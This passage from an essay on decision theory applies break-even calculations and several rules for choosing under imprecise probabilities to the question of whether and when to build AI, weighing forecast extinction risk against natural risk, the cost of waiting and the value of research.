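The tournament medians for AI risk range from 0.38% for the superforecasters to 3% for the AI experts. If n is 0.01% and only one century counts, even the lower figure is 38 times the break-even risk, so building AI for protection against nature would lower the chance of survival whichever group is right. Over 1,000 centuries, the break-even risk is 9.5%, which is above the whole range, so building AI would raise the chance of survival. The imprecision of the AI estimate doesn't change the decision in either case. Over 100 centuries, the break-even risk of 1% is inside the range, and the two groups' figures lead to opposite conclusions. Their disagreement affects the decision if the horizon is between about 3,800 and 30,500 years.

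The range is probably too low for this purpose. The forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous system by then. Someone deciding whether to build one needs to know the risk if it is built.

The natural figure is also less certain than it looks. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) puts the total natural risk of extinction at roughly 1 in a billion per year, or 1 in 10 million per century, based on an upper limit that Tegmark and Bostrom derived from the ages of planets. Its estimate for asteroids and comets alone goes up to ten times that total, an inconsistency the paper handles by accepting a wide margin of error. If 1 in 10 million per century is right, the break-even AI risk is only 0.01% over 1,000 centuries, and the whole AI range is far above that.

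The formula also favours AI by assuming that AI would remove all natural risk. If AI removed half, the break-even risk over 100 centuries would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. People could also build better telescopes and store food without AI, and any protection they gained that way would no longer count as a benefit of AI.

### What waiting costs

The choice so far has been between building AI now and never building it. People could also build it later, after more work on safety. Suppose that they wait fifty years, and that the AI risk is then a₁ instead of a₀. The chance of survival is 1 − a₀ if they build now and

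(1 − n)^0.5 × (1 − a₁)

if they wait. H has disappeared, because in both cases AI removes the natural risk for all the remaining time. The long horizon that made AI look attractive gives no reason to hurry.

If n is 0.01% per century, waiting fifty years adds 0.005 percentage points of natural risk. Waiting is then worthwhile if it removes at least one six-hundredth of a 3% AI risk, or about one seventy-sixth of a 0.38% risk. If n is at its firm limit of 0.7% per century, waiting fifty years adds 0.35 points. It would then have to cut a 3% AI risk by about a ninth, which seems achievable, but a 0.38% risk by more than nine-tenths.

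*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* works out how long to wait. People should keep waiting while the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion, faster than the background risk accumulates. If the AI risk falls by a fraction λ each year and the background risk is δ per year, the two balance when the AI risk reaches

δ / (λ + δ).

In the model's example, the AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, so people should build AI once its risk falls to about 1%. But that background risk is about 1,000 times Ord's estimate of the natural risk. With the natural risk alone, people should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. Starting from 3%, this would take about 80 years, during which natural hazards would add a total risk of 0.008%.

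The case for hurrying therefore has to come from other dangers that AI might remove. Ord's estimates for everything except AI combine to about 8.7% per century, nearly all of it from human activity. At a constant rate, that is a 4.5% risk over fifty years, so waiting fifty years would reduce the total risk only if it lowered AI risk from his estimate of 10% to below 5.8%. Nobody has measured the rates of these other dangers either, so the comparison is between two subjective estimates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also counts ordinary deaths and reaches a much higher threshold for AI risk: if success extends the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, building AI raises the life expectancy of people now alive at any AI risk below 97%.

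Different actors may also accept different levels of AI risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that a government which fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity does. If that background risk were 1% a year, the government would build AGI once the AI risk fell to about 9%. The paper raises the concern that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger, by making the risk low enough for such a government to accept but still too high for humanity. However, publishing does harm only if someone more patient would otherwise have built AGI first. If the risk was going to fall to 9% anyway and nobody else would have built it by then, the government would have built it a little later at 9% risk, and the technique lets it build at a lower risk.

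### One case for several rules

Decision theorists disagree about how to choose when a probability is a range, and the hundred-century case shows where their rules differ if it includes a compromise option. Suppose governments could allow only a restricted AI system, which carries a quarter of the AI risk but removes only a fifth of the natural risk. With n at 0.01%, the chances of surviving 100 centuries are as follows.

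| Option | If the full AI risk is 0.38% | If the full AI risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI | 99.62% | 97.00% |
| Never build it | 99.00% | 99.00% |
| Build the restricted system | 99.11% | 98.46% |

### Expected value

Someone who maximises expected value needs a single figure for the AI risk. Averaging the two medians gives 1.69%, which is above the break-even risk, so this person never builds. They would build only if they gave the AI experts' median less than 23% of the weight.

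The usual objection is that this rule treats a poorly supported 1.69% the same as a well-supported one. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes a doctor with two patients, each of whom has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for the first patient, while the second patient's results contradict one another. Expected value leads to the same treatment for both, although it seems reasonable to be more cautious with the second.

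A defender can reply that caution can also do harm, since the second patient may die untreated. In the AI case, it isn't even clear which choice is the cautious one, because over long periods a small doubt about the better-measured risk can matter more than the whole dispute about AI risk. Suppose someone thinks the natural risk is probably 0.01% per century but might be 0.11%, and humanity's survival record is only weak evidence against the higher rate. At that rate, the risk over 100 centuries is about 10%. Giving it a probability of just over 7% is enough to make building AI the better choice on average, even if the AI risk is 1.69%.

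### The worst case

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for people who represent their beliefs by a credal set, the set of probability functions described earlier. They calculate each option's expected value under every function in the set and choose the option with the highest minimum. In the table, the minimums are 97.00% for building, 99.00% for never building and 98.46% for the restricted system, so they choose never to build.

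As Hill notes, critics find this rule too cautious because it depends only on the worst case. It also requires the same caution whatever the stakes. Someone who knows nothing about the colours in an urn and allows for every possible mixture when betting a billion dollars must do the same when betting one dollar.

For AI and natural hazards, the caution can also favor either choice. If the credal set allows the natural risk to be as high as 0.7%, the worst-case chance of survival is 49.5% for never building and still 97% for building, so a person who follows the rule now builds. That choice depends on the top of the natural range, although hardly anyone believes the rate is that high.

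Hill raises another problem for any government that takes its ranges from experts. If someone narrows a range from 0–100% to 25–75%, an observer can't tell whether they have more information or are less cautious. A minister given a range of 0.38% to 3% wouldn't know whether the advisers left out 37% because they disbelieve it or because they are more willing to take a chance. Under expected value, advisers supply the probabilities and politicians supply the values, but with a single credal set, the advisers' attitude to risk can enter the range unnoticed.

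### Whatever some probability supports

Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule called E-admissibility, under which an option is permissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability function in the set. Building AI is best if the risk is 0.38%, and never building is best if the risk is 3%, so both are permissible. Never building would be the only permissible option over one century, and building would be the only one over 1,000 centuries.

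The main objection is that the rule gives no guidance in exactly the cases where people disagree. Levi allowed a second test, such as comparing worst cases, to choose among the permissible options, but the objections to that test then apply again.

The rule also excludes the restricted system. Building the full system is better when the AI risk is below the break-even point of 1%, and never building is better when it is above. The restricted system is therefore never the best option for any single AI risk figure, and a person who maximises expected value would never choose it either. Yet it has the smallest worst-case loss. It loses at most 0.5 percentage points compared with the best choice for each AI risk, while never building can lose 0.6 and building the full system can lose 2.0.

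The unanimity rule, which Hill also discusses, is more favorable to the compromise. Under it, a person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. The functions disagree about every pair of the three options, so none is ruled out, but the rule then gives even less guidance on what to do.

### More confidence for higher stakes

Hill's own proposal, in *Confidence and decision* (2013), is a formal rule based on the idea that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence a belief needs before anyone relies on it. A person has several nested credal sets instead of one. The small sets contain only the probability functions that fit the person's best judgement, and the large ones also include functions that the person can't confidently exclude. A separate setting, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, assigns larger sets to decisions with higher stakes.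 The person then applies an ordinary decision rule, such as maxmin, to the chosen set.

Climate scientists already attach confidence levels to their probability estimates. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites the IPCC's statements about how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC has high confidence that the warming is virtually certain to exceed 1.5 degrees, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5 degrees. A town planning a minor drainage scheme might rely on both statements, while engineers designing a major sea wall might rely only on the first.

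The next table applies this to AI, using invented levels of confidence. The widest AI range covers the middle 90% of tournament forecasts, and the survival chances are worst cases over 100 centuries.

| Confidence required | AI risk | Natural risk per century | Survival if AI is built | Survival if it is never built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.38% | 0.01% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Medium | 0.38% to 3% | 0.01% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
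| High | 1 in 1.1 million to 37% | Up to 0.7% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Someone who compares worst cases builds the AI at the low confidence level, refuses at the medium level and builds it again at the high level. Demanding more confidence widens the ranges for both natural and AI risk. At the high level, the worst case is worse for natural risk because that risk accumulates over 100 centuries.

The advantage of Hill's approach is that it separates the work of experts, who supply the nested sets, from that of a government, which chooses how much confidence to require. That choice is a value judgement that citizens can dispute. But the stakes are highest when the outcome is extinction, and if such decisions always use the widest set, the rule gives the same answer as maxmin with a very wide range and has the same faults. Hill's approach is more useful for smaller decisions, such as how much to spend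 on testing AI systems, where a government could reasonably act on a best guess.

People who follow Hill's rule can also make a poor series of choices, as in Elga's two bets. Hill accepts that expected value may do better there, but thinks its difficulties with severe uncertainty matter more.

### Options that hold up across many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where analysts can't agree on probabilities. As Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe it in *Tough enough?*, analysts build a computer model and run it with a great many combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails, and prefer policies that do reasonably well across all these combinations. They often measure performance by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available in a given future. They then search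 for futures in which the favoured policy does badly, and use what they find to improve it.

In an early study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and subsidies for energy-saving technology. They tested both policies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and identified the five assumptions that mattered most. The combined policy did better if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that new technologies would get cheaper or better understood as more people used them. Officials who couldn't agree on exact probabilities could still judge whether both were at least moderate.

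The figures above are enough to apply a small version of the method to AI. Combining two natural rates, three time horizons and two AI risks gives twelve futures, and building AI now is better than never building it in eight of them. The largest regret from building is 3.0 percentage points. The largest from never building is 99.5 points, because humanity would almost certainly not last 1,000 centuries at a natural risk of 0.7% per century.

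Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether such results depend on probabilities after all. Saying that a policy does well in eight of twelve futures means little unless the futures are about equally likely, and anyone can change the proportion by adding more futures. If the analysis also includes the natural rate of 1 in 10 million per century, there are six more futures, and never building is better in all of them. Building is then better in only eight of eighteen.

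Their other challenge concerns aiming for a policy that is good enough instead of the best. They suggest a defence based on approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. Similarly, a policy gets one vote for each future in which it meets some standard. If the standard is a 95% chance of survival, building gets all twelve votes and never building gets six. If it is 98%, each gets six. The defence explains why someone might count acceptable results, but not where to set the standard.

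Waiting does well, and showing this doesn't require counting futures. Suppose people wait fifty years, the AI risk doesn't rise in that time, and by the end they know whether it is above or below the break-even line. They can then build AI only if the risk is below the line. In each of the original twelve futures, this policy does at most 0.35 percentage points worse than the best choice made today. Under Lempert's method, this would be a reason to prefer plans that people can revise.

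However, the result depends on the assumptions about waiting. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during the fifty years. A fuller analysis would include futures in which careful developers pause and reckless ones don't. Lempert and his colleagues use their method to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for officials to consider, without claiming that it picks the best strategy. Here the main trade-off is between the safety gained by waiting and the human-made dangers that continue in the meantime.

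### Shrinking a noisy estimate

All these rules take the AI range as given, but one can also correct the estimate before using it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2011 essay that people shouldn't take rough estimates of a charity's effectiveness at face value. An estimate that is both rough and extreme is probably extreme partly because of error, so people should adjust it towards what they would have expected beforehand, and adjust rougher estimates more.

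If both the prior and the error follow bell curves, the corrected figure is a weighted average:

w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, where w = V₀ / (V₀ + V).

V₀ is the variance of the prior, and V is the variance of the error in the estimate. Estimates of AI risk tend to be wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose someone's prior for the risk from a new technology is centred on 0.1%, with a typical error of a factor of 10 either way, and they then see the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

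| Typical error in the 3% | Weight on the 3% | Corrected median | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 92% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Factor of 10 | 50% | 0.55% | 2.0% |
| Factor of 100 | 20% | 0.20% | 1.5% |

If the 3% estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2, the median hardly changes. If the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, the median falls to 0.20%, well below the break-even risk of 1% over 100 centuries. So it seems that a reader who is sceptical enough of the estimate should build AI.

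But expected value depends on the average, not the median, so putting the corrected median into the break-even formula gives the wrong answer. The average stays above 1% in every row because a poor estimate leaves some chance that the risk is very high. The prior alone has an average of about 1.2%. Shrinkage therefore weakens the case against building in this example but does not reverse it.

The choice of prior matters even more. Someone who thinks mainly of species that met a more capable one might start from a prior of 10%. With an error of a factor of 10, that prior raises the experts' 3% to a median of 5.5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% to 1.9%. People who choose different reference classes for AI would adjust the same estimate in opposite directions.

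It is also doubtful that a forecaster's credence needs this correction. Karnofsky's argument works best for a calculation that leaves out background knowledge, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate based on one study. An expert who says 3% has presumably already considered that most technologies don't cause extinction, so lowering the figure for that reason would count the same fact twice. The correction may suit Carlsmith's estimate better, because he multiplied six credences and such a calculation can give a result its author would not otherwise have expected, though he checked it against simpler versions.

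### When research would change the choice

People can pay for a better estimate instead of correcting a poor one. The expected value of perfect information is how much better someone would do, on average, by learning the truth before choosing than by choosing now. Research never removes all uncertainty, so this is an upper limit on what research is worth.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the idea to global catastrophic risks, using asteroids, comets and nuclear war. His example compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, which would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, with storing a year's food for everyone in the world, which would cost $1.8 trillion. Asteroid defence is about 20 times as cost-effective if only impacts are counted. But the food would also help after a nuclear war, and counting that risk too makes food storage more than twice as cost-effective as asteroid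 defence.

Perfect information would be worth $400 million when only impacts count and $2 billion when the much less certain risk of nuclear war is included. Barrett stresses that the inputs are only illustrative, and he doesn't model AI, but the pattern still makes sense. In the first case, there is a 99.9% chance that asteroid defence is the better investment, so research would rarely change the decision. In the second, there is a 20% chance that the apparent favourite, food storage, is the wrong choice.

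The same calculation works for AI, again over 100 centuries, with n at 0.01% and equal credence in 0.38% and 3%. Someone who has to choose now never builds, and the chance of survival is 99.00%. Someone who could learn the true risk first would build only if it was 0.38%, which would raise the average chance of survival to 99.31%. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.31 percentage points, about 60 times the natural risk over fifty years. Over one century or 1,000 centuries, it would be worth nothing, because neither answer would change the decision.

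An imperfect test can be worth much less than people expect. If a test of AI safety is right 80% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the average AI risk to 0.90%, just below break-even, and building becomes the better choice. The test is worth 0.05 points, about a seventh of the value of perfect information. If the test is right only 75% of the time, a reassuring result leaves the average at 1.04%, which is above break-even. The person would then refuse to build whatever the result, so the test would have no value for this choice, even though it taught them something about the risk.

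*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives a reason to fear that much AI research is like the weaker test. The essay borrows the term "partial identification" from econometrics, where it describes cases in which data can narrow a quantity to a range but no further. If years of testing narrowed the AI range from 0.38–3% to 0.6–2%, the break-even risk of 1% would still be inside it. Before paying for a study, a government could ask which results would move the estimate across 1%.

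Research on natural hazards also has some value for this decision. More data can improve the estimate of a random process without removing the randomness, as Kutej and Rass point out, and the break-even formula needs only the rate. Suppose someone gives 5% credence to a natural risk of 0.11% per century and 95% to 0.01%. On those assumptions, learning the true AI risk would be worth 0.54 percentage points over 100 centuries, and learning the true natural risk 0.44.
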